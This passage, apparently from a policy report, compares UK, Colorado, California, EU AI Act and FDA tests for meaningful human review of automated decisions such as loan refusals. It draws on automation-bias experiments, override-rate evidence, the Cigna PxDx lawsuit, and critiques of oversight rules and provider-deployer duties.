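For the refused loan, the differences over evidence matter most. The software matched the applicant to a stranger's debts, so a reviewer who checks only the data the software used will see the same debts and agree with the low score. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to check the debts against another source, such as the original credit record or what the applicant says. Colorado's "primary evidence" probably covers the original record, though the Act does not define the term. The ICO's criteria for involvement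 before a decision don't clearly require this check, but for review after a complaint, the ICO tells companies to consider any new evidence the applicant supplies.

Time barely features in any of the tests. Critics of California's draft asked that reviewers have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The California Privacy Protection Agency declined to add the words, replying that analysing the output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". A company that gave its reviewers ten seconds per file would have trouble reconciling that with the agency's reply, but the reply sets no minimum time, and the rule itself doesn't include this explanation.

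Authority to override the software is the only part that every test plainly requires, but an employee may formally have it and still be discouraged from using it by a manager who treats each override as a mistake. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's early advice on this problem, which was to train reviewers to be sceptical, tell them how often the system errs and not penalise them for overriding it. The statutory definitions don't mention penalties for disagreeing, although the AI Act's requirement of "support" might be broad enough to cover them.

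### Passing one test and failing another

If the lender let its software refuse loans unaided but sent every complaint to a trained underwriter who reopened the whole file, that would probably satisfy Colorado's definition of meaningful human review and California's appeal option. Each original refusal would still be an automated decision in the UK and California, even if the underwriter later reversed it, because nobody took part before the refusal took effect.

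If the underwriter instead reviews every application before the decision, the refusals fall outside the UK and Californian rules. Colorado's rules may still apply, and if they do, a refused applicant can ask for another review. The law firm Seyfarth expects the state's draft rules to make this "a staffed, documented process", with an independent reviewer where feasible. A lender with more than one underwriter therefore probably couldn't give the review to the one who refused the loan. The August draft would also bar the reviewer from using automated decision-making technology (ADMT) to help with the review, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*.

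A product can also meet Article 14 even if nobody uses the features that make it compliant. The developer might provide a screen that explains each score, warns about known weaknesses and has an override button. If the lender's staff click through it without reviewing the score, the refusals are still solely automated under the GDPR. Article 14 requires a specific check on individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

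One hiring process can pass the UK test for some candidates and fail it for others. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports on its examination of employers' recruitment tools. Most employers thought the tools only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose whom to advance. The ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that the employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. Managers concentrated on the highest scorers and were unlikely to look at the rest.

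In the ICO's case study, software labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager can read every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. The manager has the access, the training and presumably the authority, so the rejections would have counted as human under a test based only on a reviewer's capacities. In a contrasting example, a recruiter goes through all the scores and answers, consults other material such as CVs, and then decides on each candidate. That counts as meaningful involvement, even though the software had already ranked the candidates.

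The UK Parliament set a much lower bar for the intelligence services. Under the 2025 Act, their decisions are entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never looked at it. The police can skip the usual safeguards, such as telling the person about the decision, for reasons such as protecting an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision themselves with meaningful human involvement, so the affected person gets a review without asking for one, and possibly without knowing about it.

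### The dispute over strict tests

During California's rulemaking, some commenters called the human involvement requirement too vague. They proposed replacing "relevant" information with "necessary" information, because reviewing everything relevant might be impossible. They also wanted the test to be whether reviewers were equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate", without requiring them to review each result. The agency kept its wording and replied that reviewers do not have to analyse "all" information. It was right to reject the second change, which would have let a company call a decision human when nobody had looked at it.

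The businesses' underlying complaint is about staff time. A lender that spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 applications needs about 167 hours, roughly a month's work for one employee, and may have bought the software to save that time. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, made a related argument about later review in Colorado. It warned that companies would have less time for the people who were seriously affected if routine operational matters carried the same right to review as hiring rejections.

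Critics fear instead that a loose test would let an automated decision count as human just because someone clicked a button. The ICO's findings support this concern, since the employers seem to have sincerely believed that their managers were making the decisions. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

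The cost argument is weaker than it looks, at least in the UK. The ICO lets employers choose between involving a person in every decision and treating the decisions as automated and providing the safeguards. Because the 2025 Act made most automated decisions lawful, an employer that provides the safeguards needs reviewers only for people who ask for human review. Under a strict test, that employer can still automate rejections, but it must tell candidates. The cost argument is stronger in the EU, where a decision that fails the test is unlawful unless one of the GDPR's three exceptions applies.

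Colorado's attorney general and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, disagree about what to infer when the reviewer and the software agree. Under the attorney general's October draft, an output is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and it was consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw (2026) objects on the Chamber's behalf in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same answer as the software, so in Crenshaw's view it "penalizes accuracy" and removes the incentive to pay for human review.

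Crenshaw is right that agreement is weak evidence of influence, because careful reviewers will usually agree with good software. But companies can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information, and Crenshaw welcomes that part of the draft. If the final rules keep it, careful review beforehand could take some decisions outside Colorado's law, though the company would have to prove that the review happened. EPIC, a privacy group, pressed for stronger rules at the October hearing alongside two consumer and children's organisations.

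### What would prove that a review took place

An override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. A rate near zero could mean that reviewers approve recommendations without checking them, or that the software is nearly always right. A separate estimate of how often the software is wrong helps distinguish the two. If an audit finds that 3% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 0.1%, they have caught at most one error in thirty.

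Time per case is better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. A reviewer can't read payslips and bank statements in four seconds, but may leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. Reviewers' notes may show actual reasoning, or just the same stock sentence repeated in every file. Notes made before the reviewer sees the score would be the most convincing, and would protect the reviewer Crenshaw describes, who agrees with the software on independent grounds.

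None of the five tests requires a company to record override rates or time per case. The ICO's draft guidance comes closest. It says companies should record how a person took part in each decision. It also says they should monitor the outcomes of reviews that follow complaints, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system. This monitoring covers only the decisions people challenged. The word "should" makes both steps expectations, since ICO guidance uses "must" for legal duties.

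Colorado's Act requires deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years. Its examples, such as version identifiers and changelogs, describe the software and not what the reviewer did. The draft rules go further, and Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* says they cover who may conduct a review and what records employers need to prove it. The August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would also require a company to describe any human reviewer's role when it notifies someone of an adverse outcome. In one example, an employer tells a rejected candidate that it gave the automated score and the interviewers' scores equal weight. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the rules, graduate student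 Kerry Thornhill asked for records of what reviewers considered.

California's definition of human involvement does not require businesses to record it, so a business may have to produce evidence only if the agency investigates. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must log events automatically, and deployers must generally keep the logs for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must identify the people who verified a match. For a credit score, a log might show that an employee opened the file and clicked "decline", but not necessarily why.

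Colorado Department of Law's older *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* grade automated processing as solely automated, human reviewed or human involved. If profiling poses certain foreseeable risks, such as unfair or deceptive treatment, the company must document a data protection assessment whichever grade applies, which makes it harder to avoid paperwork by adding a reviewer.

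## How often human reviewers correct wrong recommendations

Laws that treat human review as a safeguard assume that a person who can reject a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. That is hard to check inside a bank, where nobody has a list of the mistaken credit scores. Researchers instead use cases with known answers, attach wrong recommendations to some of them, and count how often people accept those recommendations.

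### Wrong advice to doctors and caseworkers

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that taught them to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

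The scores seem to cover all six cases, including three with sound advice, so the loss on the three with unsound advice was probably larger than the overall loss. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial didn't test whether the doctors would have done better without it.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong recommendations. In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product would probably make fewer mistakes, but that might not help reviewers catch them. *TechDispatch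 #2/2025*, a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that vigilance declines when errors are rare.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, with an average of about four years' experience. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamp rules. The 31 who worked unaided got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question, and the researchers set the chatbot's accuracy between 53% and 100%. With the most accurate chatbots, caseworkers got 76% right. But a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on the questions that unaided caseworkers answered best.

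The caseworkers also rejected good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, although they could have scored 100% by copying its answers. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". Inattention may explain some of this, since 37% of participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept these participants in the main results because real caseworkers are distracted too.

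### Recommendations with a racial or gender bias

A biased tool is harder to catch because each of its recommendations can look reasonable. Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to pick candidates for interview (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025). In each scenario, participants read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, included to check that participants were paying attention.

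Across 1,526 usable scenarios, people who saw no AI recommendations, or balanced ones, chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the simulated AI was moderately biased, at levels taken from real language models, participants' choices closely matched its bias. In the severe condition, the AI recommended only white or only non-white candidates, and participants favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time for high-status jobs. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them in some conditions.

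The participants were online volunteers with no job to fill, and the résumés were AI-written. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data is almost impossible to get. The participants' choices are also hard to call errors, because the four candidates were about equally good and following the AI in any one scenario was defensible. The discrimination appears only when someone adds up many scenarios, so a conscientious reviewer who examines one file at a time may never see it.

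Professionals did no better in a European Commission experiment that included lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or loan, and earned more if an applicant they chose performed well or paid back more. About a third had no AI, about a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

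The researchers told the last group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate, but those participants followed it as readily as the others followed the fair AI. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. A lender that wants its staff to correct biased scores would apparently have to tell them so and act accordingly.

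### Combining people and software

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) notes that the losses were in decision-making, while creative tasks showed more promise. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A lender that adds human review usually expects to be in the second situation, because it buys scoring software to outperform its staff.

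Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think this picture is too pessimistic. They re-examined the same 74 studies and found that only ten told participants the right answers afterwards, in at least some conditions. The typical study had no practice round and about 30 trials, which gives people little chance to learn when the AI fails. When participants got explanations of the AI's output but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.3 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by about the same amount, though the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference could have other causes.

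If Berger and colleagues are right, lending is a bad setting for reviewers to learn in. The lender finds out whether the applicants it accepts repay, but not whether those it refuses would have, so a reviewer who wrongly confirms a refusal will rarely find out about the mistake.

### Counting the errors in 1,000 cases

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 5% are wrong. A company that follows them all makes 50 errors. Suppose instead that a reviewer checks every case, catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct recommendations. The reviewer fixes 15 errors and misses 35, but also introduces 19 new ones by overriding 2% of the 950 correct recommendations. The company now makes 54 errors, four more than without review.

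This reviewer has some skill, since overriding the same number of cases at random would have left about 81 errors. But correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one, and here the ratio is 15.

The next table holds the catch rate at 30% and varies how often the reviewer overrides correct recommendations. Halves appear because these are averages.

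| Correct recommendations overridden | All overrides, per 1,000 cases | Errors missed | Errors introduced | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| 1% | 24.5 | 35 | 9.5 | 44.5 |
| 2% | 34 | 35 | 19 | 54 |
| 4% | 53 | 35 | 38 | 73 |

The break-even point is about 1.6%. The two rates tend to rise together, because a reviewer who becomes more suspicious will reject more recommendations, both right and wrong. If the company urged its reviewer to override more, and the catch rate doubled to 60% while wrongful overrides rose to 5%, the total would rise to about 68.

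The same reviewer becomes less useful as the software gets more accurate, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct recommendations to change by mistake. If the software gets 10% of 1,000 recommendations wrong, review at the original rates cuts the errors from 100 to 88. If it gets 1% wrong, review raises them from 10 to about 27.

These figures count every error equally, but lenders and applicants would not. Suppose all 1,000 cases are recommended refusals and the reviewer can only change them to approvals. The 15 corrections are then good applicants who get loans, and the 19 new errors are loans the lender should not have made. The lender may think the corrections don't justify the new errors, but a refused applicant would still want the review.

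### Approval in practice

Override rates from working systems are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the overrides were right. EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Judges seem more independent. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies that found frequent overrides. But error rates in predicting reoffending in that trial did not differ significantly from the control group's. Another study found that a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm.

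Some low override rates have little to do with the reviewer's judgment. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Its advisers could change the category. EDPS reports that the advisers had heavy workloads and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

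In the best-known allegation of reviewers approving automated recommendations in bulk, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, were rejecting claims in batches without opening patients' files. Software called PxDx, for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checked whether Cigna covered a treatment for the patient's diagnosis, and a doctor signed off on rejecting the mismatches. According to ProPublica, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It said the software denies nobody care because the check comes after treatment, but a patient whose claim is rejected may still get the bill.

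Policyholders sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse Cigna of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that, after Cigna submitted an affidavit from one of its doctors, Judge Dale Drozd found that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

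The same order, from the end of March 2025, dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them (Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025)). The claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition survived because Cigna itself required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

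A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed another plaintiff, leaving two. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask for class certification by 29 October and Cigna file its opposition by 11 January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut. No court has yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate.

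### Cover for the tool, blame for the reviewer

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when agencies obey them. He starts from evidence, like the experiments above, that people can't reliably perform the oversight the rules expect. He argues that the rules still make a flawed algorithm look safe, so it gets less scrutiny than it would without a human reviewer. The agency adopts a tool it might otherwise have had to reject, and can blame the reviewer when the tool causes harm. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

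Green's objection is stronger where the law removes other duties in exchange for human review. Under the UK and Californian tests, a lender that adds a reviewer escapes the duties attached to automated decisions, so applicants lose those protections in exchange for a check that may catch few errors. This is close to the loophole Green describes. The objection is weaker under the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight in addition to other duties, such as accuracy. Green's objection also depends on agencies otherwise rejecting bad tools, but some would presumably use them without a reviewer.

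*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines what happens to the human reviewer when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to the failed system takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation. Elish, an anthropologist, drew the idea from high-profile accidents and the media coverage of them. People who supervise self-driving cars are now a standard example.

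The employee who clicks "decline" is in a similar position, with control over one file but not over the data, the cut-off or the time allowed for each application. The lender would normally pay any damages, so the employee risks a reprimand or dismissal more than a lawsuit. The law can still encourage applicants to blame the employee, because an applicant who wants to hold the lender vicariously liable must show that an employee did something wrong. The obvious argument is that the reviewer should have noticed the mistake. That argument is less fair given that trained doctors in the trials also missed planted errors, even with more than ten minutes per case. The EDPS recommends that after such failures organisations investigate the design of the oversight, including the tools and procedures, before they ask why one person did not stop the mistake.

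### Ways to make review work better

One response is to improve what the reviewer sees. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average assessment of three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating works only if the other models don't make the same mistake, and they probably would if all three were given the same faulty credit file.

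Explanations are a less dependable remedy. EDPS describes an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong recommendations worsened their choice of antidepressants more when a simple, limited explanation came with them. The effort of disagreeing also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer errors when each correction took extra work. A lender that lets staff accept a score with one click but requires a written justification for every override should expect few overrides.

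Reviewers can also decide before they see the output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper mainly about AI systems that audit software, cites earlier research in which this reduced people's over-reliance on AI. But reviewers then have to assess every file fully by hand, which removes much of the reason for buying the software. Their first judgments also have to be reasonably accurate, and the Los Angeles caseworkers were wrong half the time when working alone.

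In selective review, people check only the doubtful cases. In the earlier example, suppose the software can flag 200 of the 1,000 cases as uncertain, and these include 40 of the 50 errors. The same reviewer, checking only those 200, fixes 12 errors and introduces about three. That leaves 41 errors, compared with 54 after full review and 50 with no review. The evidence that selective review helps is mostly indirect, such as Vaccaro's finding that combining people and AI brings gains where people are better than the AI. Selective review also depends on the software flagging its own errors as uncertain, and it may not flag a score based on someone else's debts. In the UK, the 800 unreviewed decisions would also count as automated. Random sampling doesn't rely on the software's confidence, but the EDPS points out that it usually finds errors after the decision has taken effect and leaves people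 outside the sample without a check.

Training might help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) classed 3.9% of responses from cadets at West Point, the US military academy, as following incorrect AI advice, against 9.0% of responses from the general public. But cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, and the doctors in Pakistan had been trained too. EDPS cites research suggesting that direct exposure to the system's failures is what reduces automation bias.

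Airport security software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. EDPS recommends the technique for keeping reviewers alert but gives no figures for how much it helps. A lender could do the same with invented applications paired with recommendations it knows are wrong, provided that it removes them before any decision goes out. Reviewers would get feedback that refused applicants can't supply, and the lender could estimate how often reviewers catch errors. If it planted 50 errors and reviewers' true catch rate was 30%, the estimate would usually be within 13 percentage points of the true rate. The lender would also have to plant correct recommendations to learn how often reviewers overturn those.

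## How a product's stated purpose divides duties between developer and deployer

Reviewers miss many wrong recommendations, so it matters who was required to make the software accurate before it reached them. Under product rules, that often depends on what the developer said the software was for. A regulator can classify loan-scoring software before anyone applies for a loan by reading its manual and advertisements, but whether a refused loan is an automated decision depends on how staff handled that application.

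The EU's AI Act and the US rules on medical software both assign duties based on a product's stated purpose, but they treat human review in opposite ways. Under the AI Act, a developer can't take a hiring or credit tool out of the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer. Under the US rules, software that lets a doctor check the basis of its recommendations can be exempt from regulation as a medical device.

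### Who counts as provider and deployer

Under the AI Act, the "provider" is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. In the loan example, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. A lender that built its own scoring software would be both.

If the system is high-risk, the provider has most of the duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data, write technical documentation, and design the system to be accurate and open to human oversight. Before selling the system, the provider must also assess whether it meets these requirements. For hiring and credit tools, no outside body has to check that assessment.

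The deployer's duties, mostly in Article 26, concern how it uses the system. A lender must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. If the lender has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide on their loans. Legislators relaxed the Act's general duty on AI literacy this summer, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that deployers of high-risk systems must still meet specific competence and training requirements.

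Article 26 also makes the deployer responsible for input data that it controls. If a lender's employee had uploaded a stranger's credit file, the lender would be responsible for the mistake. In the running example the software made the false match, so a regulator would probably look first at the provider's duty to make the system accurate. A lender that noticed several false matches and kept using the system could also be in breach.

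### Intended purpose and the high-risk list

The Act defines intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation are the evidence of that purpose. A use outside it may still be "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the provider must consider when managing risks.

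An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. Or its use can be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The listed uses include recruiting or selecting people and evaluating an individual's creditworthiness.

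The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, explain how to apply these tests. Consultation closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will presumably start from them.

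The European Commission considers only intended purpose when determining whether a use is on the Annex III list. Human involvement "has no effect", because a reviewer doesn't change what the software is for. The loan software is therefore on the list whether the lender's employee studies every file or rejects applications without reading them. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) draws the same conclusion for employers, whose tools can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

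Two systems that do nearly the same thing can be classified differently. Software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, and shows the ranking to nobody else, is not on the high-risk list. The list does include software that an employment agency's caseworkers use to suggest vacancies to jobseekers. Only this second system affects which vacancies someone else shows them. A similar distinction applies to credit. A tool that assesses companies from their balance sheets is not high-risk, and in the draft this remains true if it also assesses an owner who personally backs the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary.

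### The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that is on the list if its intended task meets at least one of four conditions:

- It is a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as tidying a text without changing its conclusion.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistent marking by a teacher. The system must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
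- It is a preparatory task, such as indexing files or finding the legal provisions that apply to a case.

The European Commission would read all four narrowly. Software can be preparatory if it gives general information to an official, but not if it produces "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case". That excludes the loan software, which recommends "decline". Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond a narrow procedural task because it influences the person who reads them.

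Human involvement can help a provider show that a task is narrow or preparatory, but requiring a reviewer does not by itself make the system exempt.

In hiring, the exemption covers software that schedules interviews, checks professional licences against an official register, or organises CVs in a searchable database, but not software that scores or shortlists candidates. A tool that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter has already set the tasks and qualifications, but not if it chooses the qualifications itself, because that can affect who gets the job.

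A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. Profiling has the same meaning here as in the GDPR, so scoring an individual's credit clearly counts. The rule applies even when the people profiled are not the applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool compares recruiters' choices with past hiring patterns. Such a tool would normally qualify under the third condition, but this one loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

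Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must record their reasons before marketing the system and register it in an EU database. In 2026 legislators kept the registration requirement but reduced the information providers must submit. Regulators can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

Registration leaves more of a record than New York's hiring law, which doesn't require employers to publish anything if they decide it doesn't apply to them. But providers register a system, whether as high-risk or as exempt, only if they accept that its use is on the list. A provider that describes a candidate filter as a general search tool, for example, may decide that its use isn't on the list and register nothing.

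### When the deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of three things:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

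A lender that sells a scoring tool to other banks under its own brand would meet the first condition, although it can agree with the original developer to divide the duties differently. The third condition matters most for general-purpose software. According to DLA Piper (2026), organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk, since people can use them for almost anything.

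The European Commission judges an AI system's intended purpose by how the provider presents it. If a provider markets a system as suitable for a wide range of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote it. To be effective, an exclusion must be clear and concrete, and appear across all the provider's materials.

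Suppose an employer asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank 200 job applicants. If the chatbot's developer advertises it for "every task in your business", the developer is probably already the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer is its deployer. If the developer's manual, website and usage policy all clearly rule out screening job applicants, the employer may have changed the intended purpose and become the provider. The employer might then have to produce technical documentation for a model it cannot inspect, even though it used the chatbot in the same way in both cases.

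The original developer must normally help the new provider by supplying information and technical access. Article 25 removes that obligation if the developer clearly specified that no one was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A well-drafted exclusion can therefore both keep the developer out of the provider role and release it from helping whoever takes that role on. Colorado's 2026 Act similarly ties a developer's liability to the uses it intended.

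This is hard on small employers, who are the least able to do a provider's work and probably the least likely to read the manual. But a developer that has honestly ruled out a use, and has not profited from advertising it, can fairly claim that it shouldn't be held responsible for that use. It's also unclear how much an employer must do to "modify" a purpose. Building a screening product on top of the chatbot presumably qualifies, but pasting in a few CVs might not. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

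### The revised timetable

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, but European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit;
- 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

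The delay occurred partly because there were too few technical standards. Systems that follow these standards are legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. The Commission wanted the start date to depend on when standards were ready, but the Council and the Parliament chose fixed dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

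A provider that lawfully markets at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A lender could therefore buy a 2027 scoring model in 2029 and use it outside these rules. This gives developers a reason to release products early and avoid changing them, although few software companies can leave a product unchanged for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

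### Decision support for doctors in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its developer intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. Many devices need the agency's clearance or approval before sale. In 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress took some clinical decision support software out of the definition of a device. To qualify, a software function must meet four criteria:

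1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

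All four criteria concern what the developer intends. The first two separate raw data from information that someone has already interpreted. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) treats a single blood glucose result as medical information and continuous glucose monitor readings as a pattern. Software that reads a radiologist's written report can meet the first criterion, but software that analyses the scan itself cannot. The third criterion excludes software for patients, however simple.

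Much hospital software uses patient records to make recommendations to doctors, so its status often depends on the fourth criterion. The rationale is that a doctor who can check a recommendation provides a safeguard, which makes the regulator's advance check less necessary. A doctor who can't tell why the software recommended a drug can only trust the recommendation or ignore it, and the FDA would then want to examine what the software does.

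The FDA recommends that developers meet the criterion by stating the intended users and patients, identifying the input data, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing data. These are recommendations, so a developer can use another method if it lets doctors review the basis for the software's advice.

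One of the FDA's examples is software that reads a patient's records after a mammogram and lists follow-up options. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and clearly labelled its purpose, users and patient population. It is still a device, and would be even with more training cases, because the doctor cannot see which facts it took from the records, how independent the test data was from the training data, or which variables drove the recommendation.

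The fourth criterion requires that a doctor be able to review the recommendation, not that anyone does so. Because of the danger of automation bias, the FDA doesn't accept that software for urgent decisions can meet the criterion. A doctor with more time may still miss an error, as the trial in Pakistan showed.

### What the FDA changed in 2026

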